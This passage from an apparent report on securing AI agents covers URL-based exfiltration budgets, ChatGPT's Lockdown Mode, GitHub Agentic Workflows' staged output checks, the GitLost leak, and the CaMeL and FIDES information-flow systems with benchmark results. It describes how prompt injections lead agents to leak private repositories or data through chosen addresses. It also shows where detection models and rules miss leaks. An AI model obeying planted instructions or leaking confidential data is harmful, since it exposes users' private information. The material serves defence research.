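If there are 36 permitted addresses, one request can reveal up to log₂ 36, or about 5.2, bits. A six-digit code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits. Three requests could narrow the code down to about 21 values, and a fourth could identify it.

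An agent that composes its own addresses can reveal far more at once. If each of 250 characters could be any of 64 letters, digits and symbols, one address could hold 1,500 bits, as much as about 290 choices among 36 addresses. So these rules can make it impractical to leak a long document, but an agent could still leak a name or a short code. These figures are upper limits, because the model may choose wrongly or the requests may arrive out of order.

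The number of requests matters more than the number of addresses, because doubling the requests doubles the total leaked, while doubling the addresses adds only one bit per request. OpenAI acknowledges this remaining leak in its paper, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger suggests storing responses for a few minutes or not letting the agent request the same address twice in a session. With 36 addresses, a ban on repeats would cap the total at about 140 bits, however long the session. The ban would barely protect the six-digit code, which takes only four requests to leak, and the cap would be higher for a site with thousands of recorded pages.

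Developers who use Claude's fetch tool can limit the number of fetches, but Anthropic sets no limit by default. The limit applies to Claude's work on each user message, so the total can keep growing over a long conversation. A limit of three fetches would offer some protection for a six-digit code, but many research tasks need dozens. Limits on requests therefore can't fully replace keeping private data away from an agent that reads untrusted pages. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* advised using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

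### What users can learn from the warning

When ChatGPT can't verify a link, it may open a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". The dialog shows the address and a warning that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. The user can copy the link or open it.

This is the third level of fidelity, exact arguments. It works better here than for an email with an attachment because the address is most of what a simple page request sends, so the user sees nearly all the outgoing data.

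Private data in a link can be hard to recognize. Users who find their own email address in the link have a good reason to refuse. But many ordinary links contain long strings of random-looking characters, and private data can be encoded to look the same, so a user usually can't tell an article's reference number from an encoded client name.

The dialog also advises users to make sure they trust the link. This is close to asking whether the site seems trustworthy, a question OpenAI designed its check to avoid. Users can't answer it any better than the software could, and even a reputable site shouldn't receive a client's prices.

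OpenAI's March article describes a more useful approach, in which the software shows the user the information that would be sent. A user can act on a message like "This link contains your home address." But the software has to recognize the information first, which is hard if it's encoded or if only the choice of web address reveals it.

Neither OpenAI article reports how users respond to these warnings. Participants in the earlier experiments often approved harmful actions that were easier to recognize, so the warning is probably a weak safeguard. It should at least appear less often than a prompt for every page would.

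The other fallback, telling the agent to try a different site, requires no judgment from the user. It makes sense when the agent chose the page and can probably find the same information elsewhere. The warning is more useful when the user wants that particular page and knows where the link came from.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode spares the user most of these decisions by blocking the requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presented it as intended for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI began offering it on the Free, Go, Plus, Pro and self-serve Business plans in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

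ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode setting limits web browsing to copies of web content that OpenAI has already stored, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* (current as of early December 2026). The setting also turns off agent mode and Deep Research, and it prevents ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web or downloading files for analysis. Users can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.

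Even with exact matching, a site's owner can learn something from which page the agent chose. Cached browsing prevents this because ChatGPT reads a stored copy and the owner receives no request. However, search results may be old or missing.

Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injections from reaching the model. An instruction planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Data can also leave through connected apps. Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable these apps in company-managed workspaces, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write or post anything unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex.

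On personal accounts, users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. Someone who needs today's timber prices but gets only an old page has a reason to do so. That one decision applies to the whole chat, and they make it before they know which addresses the agent will request.

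## GitHub Agentic Workflows: holding every write for inspection

GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, released GitHub Agentic Workflows in February 2026. Unlike Lockdown Mode, which restricts what an agent can request while it works, this system restricts what an agent can publish. The agent can't post anything itself, so it submits requests that other software inspects after the agent has stopped.

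Teams use GitHub Agentic Workflows for chores such as sorting bug reports, correcting documentation and writing tests. A team writes instructions in plain language, and a compiler turns them into a job for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation system. An agent such as Claude, Codex or Copilot then does the work, often overnight, when nobody is there to approve individual steps. GitHub's article on the design, *Under the hood*, assumes the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has.

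### One comment, from draft to publication

Suppose the joinery firm has a public repository for a small program that calculates board lengths. A customer reports a rounding error by opening an issue, which is a public discussion thread. The firm's workflow has an agent read each new issue and reply with a comment.

1. The agent reads the issue and the code with read-only permission. It drafts a reply and calls a tool for adding comments. The tool stores the request, with the issue's number and the text, and posts nothing.
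2. The agent stops. Software searches its output files for the workflow's own passwords and keys, and masks any it finds.
3. A second model reads the stored request and gives a verdict of pass or fail.
4. Fixed rules check that this workflow may post comments and has not exceeded its limit, which is one per run by default. They also clean the text.
5. A separate job, with permission to write to issues, posts the comment.

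This order comes from *Security Architecture*, part of GitHub's product documentation. The earlier article lists removing secrets as the last of the fixed checks. In both versions, the agent finishes before the inspection begins, so unlike Claude Code's agent in auto mode, it can't try another approach after a refusal.

| Stage | Fixed rules or model | What it reads | What happens if it finds a problem |
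|---|---|---|---|
| Secret removal | Fixed rules | Text files in the agent's output folder | It masks all but the first three characters of the secret |
| Threat detection | Model, plus any scanners the team adds | Stored requests, proposed code changes and the workflow's instructions | The run publishes nothing |
| Operation limits | Fixed rules | Type and number of requests | Requests outside the limits go no further |
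| Content cleaning | Fixed rules | Text of each request | It replaces links to unapproved sites with "(redacted)" |
| Publication | Fixed rules | Requests that passed | Requests that depend on a failed one don't run |

The stages run in order, and publication starts only after the detection model finishes and returns a "safe" verdict, so a crash should block the comment just as a detected threat would. Secret removal runs even after an earlier failure, because the logs of a failed run can contain passwords too. If the third of five requests fails, the first two stay published because there is no undo, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

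Teams can loosen the detection stage by putting a workflow in "warn mode". On July 12, 2026, the detection model returned no result for one run in the public repository where GitHub develops the product. Because that workflow was in warn mode, the software still opened a pull request, with a notice that a person had to review it before any further automation. The changes don't affect the code until someone merges them, but anyone can read a pull request in a public repository, so warn mode doesn't protect confidential text there.

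The detection model has no write permission and no access to the repository itself. It uses the same AI engine as the agent, with different instructions, so the two models may make the same mistakes, as with Claude Code's reviewer.

### What the agent can reach

Read-only permission would do little good if the agent could find a key with wider rights. Programs in a GitHub Actions job normally share one virtual machine, where any of them can read the keys stored in its settings. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container, an isolated environment on that machine, and keeps the keys in two other containers.

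The gateway holds the keys for GitHub and other tools and passes on the agent's calls. The API proxy holds the key for the language model. The agent sends its model requests to the proxy, which forwards them using the key, so the agent never has the key. GitHub cautions that the proxy does not verify which program is calling. Any other code running in the agent's container could therefore use the model too, although it couldn't read the key there.

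Keeping every secret out of the container takes continual work. GitHub's July 2026 release notes list a fix that excluded another group of credentials from the agent's environment.

A firewall routes all of the agent's web traffic through a proxy server that allows only the domains on the workflow's list. Even for a coding job, such a list blocks some harmless traffic. In one of GitHub's test runs on July 12, the firewall blocked a site that supplies packages for the Go programming language. The test build failed in the same run, possibly because of the block.

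The firewall judges the destination, not the content. It also has no bearing on the joinery firm's comment, which leaves through the publishing job.

GitHub also filters what the agent reads. In public repositories, the default setting hides content from the agent unless an owner, member or collaborator wrote it. That reduces the risk of prompt injection, but a workflow that answers customers' bug reports has to read what strangers write. GitHub's *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* recommends a sorting workflow as a starting point for public repositories, and that workflow reads all incoming content, including from untrusted users.

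### What fixed rules can recognize

Suppose the agent's stored requests contained four things the joinery firm would not want to publish.

| In the stored requests | What the fixed rules do |
|---|---|
| The access key that the workflow uses for the firm's parts database | Mask it |
| A link to timber-offers.example, which is not on the firm's list | Replace it with "(redacted)" |
| Two comments, where the workflow allows one | Publish no more than one |
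| The sentence "Harlow Kitchens gets 15% off our list prices" | Nothing |

The software can check the first three cases against an exact reference, which is a stored value, a list or a number. The fourth is an ordinary English sentence, and nothing in its form marks it as confidential.

The removal step searches only for the exact values of the secrets that the workflow's configuration refers to, so it would miss a password that an employee had left in an old settings file. Teams can add a scanner such as TruffleHog, which recognizes many kinds of credentials by their format. A clean result then means that the text contains no credential of a kind the scanner recognizes.

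Text matching also doesn't cover images. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots, including billing records, to public GitHub repositories, in a leak that affected over 300 organizations. Nothing connects those screenshots with Agentic Workflows, but that system's secret removal would not detect such images because it searches only five types of text file.

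The link rule should also stop a comment from loading an image from an unapproved site, which is how private data left Copilot Cowork. But the firewall and the link rule use the same list of approved domains. If the joinery firm adds a site so that the agent can download a file from it, the agent's public comments can also link to that site.

Only the detection model could catch the sentence about Harlow Kitchens. It might flag the discount as commercial information, but it can't check whether the figure comes from a private file or the firm's website. The firm can help by adding an instruction that comments must never mention a client's prices, just as a specific restriction helped the Cumulative Consent Ledger's monitor.

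It is unknown how often the detection model would catch such a sentence. Neither of GitHub's descriptions of the architecture gives a miss rate or a false alarm rate for any stage. The automated tests visible in the product's repository mostly check that tools and builds work and don't measure how many leaks the stages stop.

### GitLost: private reading, public writing

On July 7, 2026, the AI security company Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a leak it had produced in a test of Agentic Workflows. The workflow in the test could read an organization's private repositories, and it answered issues with public comments. After reading an outsider's issue, the agent posted a private repository's README, the file that introduces a project, in one of these comments. No one approved the comment first, and GitHub's guardrails did not stop it, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let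 GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

Such a comment looks normal under the fixed rules, because the workflow was allowed to comment and a README usually contains no passwords. Separating read and write permissions didn't help either, because an agent with read-only permission can still repeat what it reads. In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, attributes the leak to a mismatch between the agent's broad read access and its untrusted input. Because the workflow could also post public comments, it met all three conditions of the "lethal trifecta". The firewall could not have stopped the leak, since the data left in a comment on GitHub itself.

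This mismatch does not arise by default. According to documentation from May 2026, GitHub's tools let an agent read the current repository and all public ones, but a team has to supply an extra key before the agent can read other private repositories. Once the team does, the default setting lets the agent read everything the key covers.

The gateway could already restrict where an agent wrote, based on which repositories it was allowed to read. But as of April 2026, the gateway's documentation (GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg*) paired the broadest reading setting with a rule that accepted every write. The rule therefore didn't protect a team that added a broad key and kept the default reading setting.

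GitHub knew that Noma would publish but did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub also had not added Noma's proposed note to the documentation, which would have warned teams about sharing keys between repositories.

On July 12, GitHub merged a code change, *feat: implement private-to-public-flows* (2026), that refers to default protections against moving private data to public places and lets teams turn them off. One protection appears to limit an agent to public repositories in certain runs, and another depends on whether the destination is public. Teams can exempt individual tools, but strict mode, which is on by default, rejects a blanket exemption.

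The code change doesn't mention GitLost, and only the timing connects the two. In *Under the hood*, GitHub had already promised controls based on whether a repository is public or private, so it may have planned them before Noma's disclosure.

These controls don't depend on understanding the text. They could stop the sentence about Harlow Kitchens if the agent had read it in a private repository, but they could also stop a harmless sentence from the same repository. FIDES extends this idea with data labels.

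Teams can also avoid the mismatch by limiting what the agent can read. One setting restricts it to the current repository, and another restricts it to public repositories. An agent that answers bug reports about a public program rarely needs the company's private files.

### Which tasks can wait

Staged review suits work that nobody needs within minutes and that the agent can finish without seeing the effect of its writes, such as documentation. GitHub's *Automating cross-repo documentation with GitHub Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes how the team behind Aspire, a Microsoft tool for developers, turns finished product changes into proposed documentation, which subject experts then review.

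The agent can plan several writes in advance. For example, it can request a new issue and a comment on that issue, using a temporary ID because the issue doesn't exist yet. It can also make one request conditional on the success of another. But it can't ask a customer a question, wait for the answer and continue in the same run, because it has stopped by the time the question appears. A live support chat or a negotiation on Facebook Marketplace would need a new run for every message.

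Labeling issues may need very little review. If the firm lets the agent choose one of eight labels, the choice can reveal at most three bits (log₂ 8) about anything the agent has read, whereas a new issue can contain up to 65,000 characters of text. GitHub's threat model excludes hidden signals, such as a message encoded in the choice of label, which seems reasonable when they can carry so little information.

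### Where a person can help

Agentic Workflows does not require a person to review every write. Depending on the configuration, it can publish comments and even merge pull requests automatically. But the separation between requesting and publishing makes it easy to add a review, and GitHub names approval gates as a benefit of this design. The separation adds one job to each run.

The best place for a reviewer is after the automatic checks and immediately before publication, when the agent can no longer change the text. With the default limit, the reviewer reads one comment per run, however many steps the agent took. Approving each step instead would mean judging dozens of file reads, most of them harmless, without seeing what the agent would eventually write.

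An employee of the joinery firm also has knowledge that isn't available to the rules or the detection model. Someone who deals with Harlow Kitchens would probably recognize its discount as confidential if they read the comment. The review screen should show the full text, the destination and whether that destination is public. A list of the private repositories the agent had read would help the reviewer judge when to be more careful.

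A person normally reviews a pull request before deciding whether to merge it. That review works for checking code or documentation, but in a public repository, any confidential content in the pull request is already public by then.

GitHub also offers a preview mode, which shows what a workflow would do without doing it. This helps a team test a new workflow, but the comment a reviewer approves in a preview may not be the one that gets published. Publishing would probably take a new run, in which the agent might write something different. To avoid this, the publishing job should post the stored text that the reviewer read, and fail if the text's digest has changed.

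A project with fifty new issues a day would still produce fifty comments to read, and reviewers would probably start to skim. The firm could automatically post comments from workflows that read only public material, and ask an employee to read comments from workflows with access to private files.

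## CaMeL and FIDES: deciding by where the data came from

GitHub's controls on moving private data to public places depend on which repository an agent has read. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, applies the same idea to every piece of data. Software labels each value the agent handles, passes the labels on when the agent combines values, and checks them before a tool call runs. Two research systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, use it for language-model agents.

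### Labels and the rule for sending

Each value has two labels. One lists who may read it. The other marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. When the agent derives a new value z from x and y, z inherits the stricter label of each kind:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

The symbol ∩ keeps only the people on both lists. The agent may send data d to a set of recipients R only if every recipient may read d:

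send(R, d) may run only if R ⊆ readers(d)

Suppose the joinery firm's assistant writes an email that quotes the public brochure and the private cost sheet. Anyone may read the brochure, but only the owner and the purchasing manager may read the costs:

readers(email) = everyone ∩ {owner, purchasing manager} = {owner, purchasing manager}

The assistant can send this email to the purchasing manager but not to Harlow Kitchens. Blind-copying Harlow would also block the email, because every recipient has to be a permitted reader. The software doesn't have to recognize a supplier price, since it checks only the labels.

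*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the paper that presents FIDES, adds a second rule that calls for consequential actions, such as payments, may run only if no untrusted data influenced them. The rule about readers limits what a prompt injection can leak, but an attacker could still get the agent to send permitted content to permitted people.

A developer can require both rules or accept either one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same Microsoft team, tested FIDES with either rule being enough to send data. An email could therefore go to someone who wasn't a permitted reader if the decision to send it was based only on trusted data, because the user was assumed to have intended this. That assumption fails for the joinery firm's price list. The user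 asked for the email but didn't mean to send the workbook's cost sheet, which would go out anyway. Requiring both rules would stop this, but would also stop an owner from deliberately sharing a confidential file with a new client.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so an instruction planted in a result can change what it does next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), plans the steps first. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

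1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program step by step, fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so a planted instruction can't make it send anything.
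4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which makes the address untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy. If the user's policy already lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user.

A planted instruction could still make the second model return an attacker's address. Willison's two-model design from 2023 had this weakness because it didn't track where the address came from. CaMeL can catch this at the last step.

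The drawback is that the program has to be written in advance to handle whatever the agent may find. This is hardest when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on simpler office and banking tasks.

### FIDES: hiding data until the agent needs it

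FIDES lets the agent decide what to do as it goes. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the agent's conversation has so far, FIDES stores the data and gives the model only a variable name. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading the data.

Some tasks require looking at the content. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one. A second model without tools reads the emails and answers only yes or no, so its answer can hardly carry a planted instruction. The second model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could cause a false calendar entry but couldn't make the agent email a file.

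The agent can also open a variable and read everything in it. From then on, FIDES treats the agent's conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions or asks the user about them. CaMeL's planning model can't open variables.

### Results on AgentDojo

Both teams tested their systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark that the Agent Step-Up researchers also used. It has 97 user tasks and 70 tools across four areas (office, travel, banking and Slack).

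Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, using GPT-4o for both. The first four rows show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, labels and checks | FIDES, labels and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
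| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored as successful attacks but the researchers, after reading the runs, did not. The checks stopped the attacks even for the ordinary agent, but FIDES completed more tasks under those checks, about 50% on average compared with 42%. It did worse on travel, mainly because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its average lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

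The zero is a best case, because the researchers labeled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a company can't know in advance where attacks will appear. FIDES also missed many cases on the benchmark in *Ghost in the Agent*.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the original team's results for CaMeL. It doesn't specify whether CaMeL's policy checks were on, and the completion rates seem to come from runs under attack. Three teams with competing designs have since run CaMeL themselves, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026).

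| Test of CaMeL | Tasks | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team, o4-mini | All four areas | Not specified | 62.5% to 81.4%, depending on area | 1 of 963 |
| Original team, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All four areas | Not specified | 1.4% to 53.8%, depending on area | 0 of 963 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Banking | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Banking | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
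| *Language-Based Agent Control* | Slack | On | 33.3% | 0 of 105 |
| *SecureClaw* | All four areas | Not specified | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

The policy checks appear to stop CaMeL from completing nearly half of the banking tasks it could otherwise complete. The margin of error is wide because there are only 16 different banking tasks, and the test was run by a competitor with little reason to tune CaMeL well. But a second model showed a similar drop, and so did the label-based system in *Language-Based Agent Control*, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Many tasks require actions that a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file.

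The low attack counts are weaker evidence for the labels than they appear. In the *Language-Based Agent Control* tests, every model resisted all 105 attacks even with policies off, so the labels had no successful attacks to prevent. Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack required an action that the user's task would never include. Planning before reading generally stops those attacks without labels.

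### Fewer prompts, at a higher cost

Kolluri and colleagues measured how often each design has to ask the user. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model which labels and policies apply, so it can look for a plan that doesn't break them. These are the results with GPT-5 on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks:

| Agent | Completed without asking | Completed with any number of approvals | Approvals needed in total |
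|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks about every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The totals are averages over five runs and count only completed tasks. FIDES asked for confirmation roughly once for every two completed tasks, and Prudentia roughly once for every eleven. Completion rates in the earlier tests were therefore low partly because those tests did not allow anyone to approve an exception.

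Prudentia depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, it needed more approvals than FIDES and completed fewer tasks without asking. On WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, it needed no approvals and stopped every attack, but the only tasks were commenting and upvoting, which an agent can do without reading what other people wrote.

With GPT-4o, FIDES averaged 1.5 to 3.3 cents per task, depending on the area, or 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as the ordinary agent with labels. Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents. The researchers had not yet tried to reduce these costs, but for most office work a few cents matter less than an interruption.

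### A different question for the user

An ordinary approval gate asks the user whether to allow an action. A system with labels stops for a specific reason, such as a recipient who isn't a permitted reader, and the prompt can ask about that reason. The prompt can also ask the user to endorse a source, which means treating its untrusted content as trusted.

| Question | What the user needs to know | What a "yes" covers |
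|---|---|---|
| "Send this email to Harlow Kitchens?" | Everything the email contains | One email |
| "May Harlow Kitchens receive data from the purchasing ledger?" | Who is entitled to see the ledger | One email or a lasting exception, depending on the design |
| "Treat this message as trusted?" | Whether the message is genuine and free of planted instructions | Every later action based on the message |

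One endorsement can replace many approval prompts. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten tasks that would each normally need approval. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. Prudentia has no equivalent for releasing confidential data. The user decides on each call that would release it, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

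People can probably answer the question about the ledger better than the one about the email. The joinery firm's owner knows that clients shouldn't see purchasing data, and can say so without opening the workbook. The source's name comes from the label, which a prompt injection can't rewrite. To endorse the email, the user has to judge whether it contains a planted instruction, possibly in hidden text. A wrong answer about the email also does more damage, because it covers all ten tasks.

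None of these studies tested the new questions on people. Kolluri and colleagues assumed the user would approve whatever a successful task required, and left prompt design to future work. The closest evidence comes from the Cumulative Consent Ledger experiment. Volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when they saw a file's history and the user's restriction, but the experiment still asked them whether to allow the action.

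Fewer prompts should leave users more attention for each one. But Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only for harmless tasks, so their figures don't show whether users would catch more attacks.

### Labels that spread

Combining data can remove permitted readers but never add any. If the assistant reads the cost sheet, everything it writes later in that conversation may inherit the sheet's label, even an email that only describes the brochure. The software can't easily tell which parts of the conversation the model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies this as a basic difficulty, because a language model processes all its sources as one stream of text. The ordinary agent's drop from 93% to 20% of Slack tasks shows how severely this can limit what an agent can do.

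Hiding data in variables is the main remedy. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so it inherits fewer labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests "soft" labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. These estimates can be wrong, so soft labels give up some certainty to let the agent do more.

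A system can also let an agent use one small, checked piece of untrusted data for a single purpose. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives the example of an error log that attackers may have influenced. The agent can use a file path from the log to choose which file to edit, once software has checked the path, but nothing in the log can mark the edit as approved. In 400 coding runs with this system, agents completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized actions.

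### Writing policies and getting labels right

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL requires users to write and maintain its policies. This worries Willison, who has trouble with such policies even after two decades of work on application security. Participants in Yan's study also blocked less overreach with rules they had written in advance than by approving each action.

Users may not have to write many policies, however. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo with three general policies, and treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. A company could similarly take a file's permitted readers from its existing sharing settings.

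Labels inferred this way can be wrong. If the joinery firm's workbook inherits the permissions of the sales folder, the software will treat the cost sheet as readable by clients. FIDES can label parts of a tool's result separately, but only if something identifies the sheet as confidential. The Northern Irish police had the same problem, since their filter relied on a label that nobody had applied. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company could relabel a document as trusted after a prompt injection detector clears it, but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee.

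Software can also lose a correct label. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer text. They wrote their own interpreter and proved its tracking rules correct with the proof checker Lean.

Odersky and colleagues warn that labels also disappear once a value enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. Their system, TACIT, avoids this by showing the agent's model a placeholder while the user sees the real content. In their test, an agent using MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 11 of 131 trials without this protection and in none with it. For agents that work across several requests, *SPA* (2026) proposes combining labels with a plan made in advance.

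### Harmful text that breaks no rule

Text can do harm without being confidential or changing which tools the agent uses. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, credit CaMeL with full protection against planted commands and forbidden data flows, but none against text that distorts the agent's judgment. For example, self-praise in a scientific paper could raise its score from a reviewing agent. A planted instruction could also make FIDES's second model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person. A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of any outside email.

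Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on, twice CaMeL's rate, partly because its model can endorse a source while planning, before it reads any untrusted data. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both looked just like the task, because the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent followed the request, and only someone who knew what the user owed could have recognized the payment as wrong.

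### What an action itself reveals

An action can disclose private data even if its content is public. Suppose the joinery firm's owner tells the assistant to send Harlow Kitchens the standard price increase notice if the profit on Harlow's last order was below 10%. Harlow is allowed to read the notice, but receiving it reveals something about the profit.

FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues chose to track only the data that goes into a call, because tracking every influence on the agent's choices would rule out almost any visible action after the agent had read something private. CaMeL blocks a send that depends directly on private data, but Garby and colleagues found that it misses some indirect cases, such as when private data leads the program to skip a step and leave a public value unchanged.

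A single leak of this kind often does little harm, but an attacker who can make the agent repeat the choice learns more each time, and CaMeL doesn't track what its retries reveal. Garby and colleagues' proof covers choices between actions, but not what someone can learn from whether a program finishes. In a case like the price increase, a developer could have the assistant prepare the notice and then ask the owner whether to send it, stating in the prompt that the decision depended on the profit figures.
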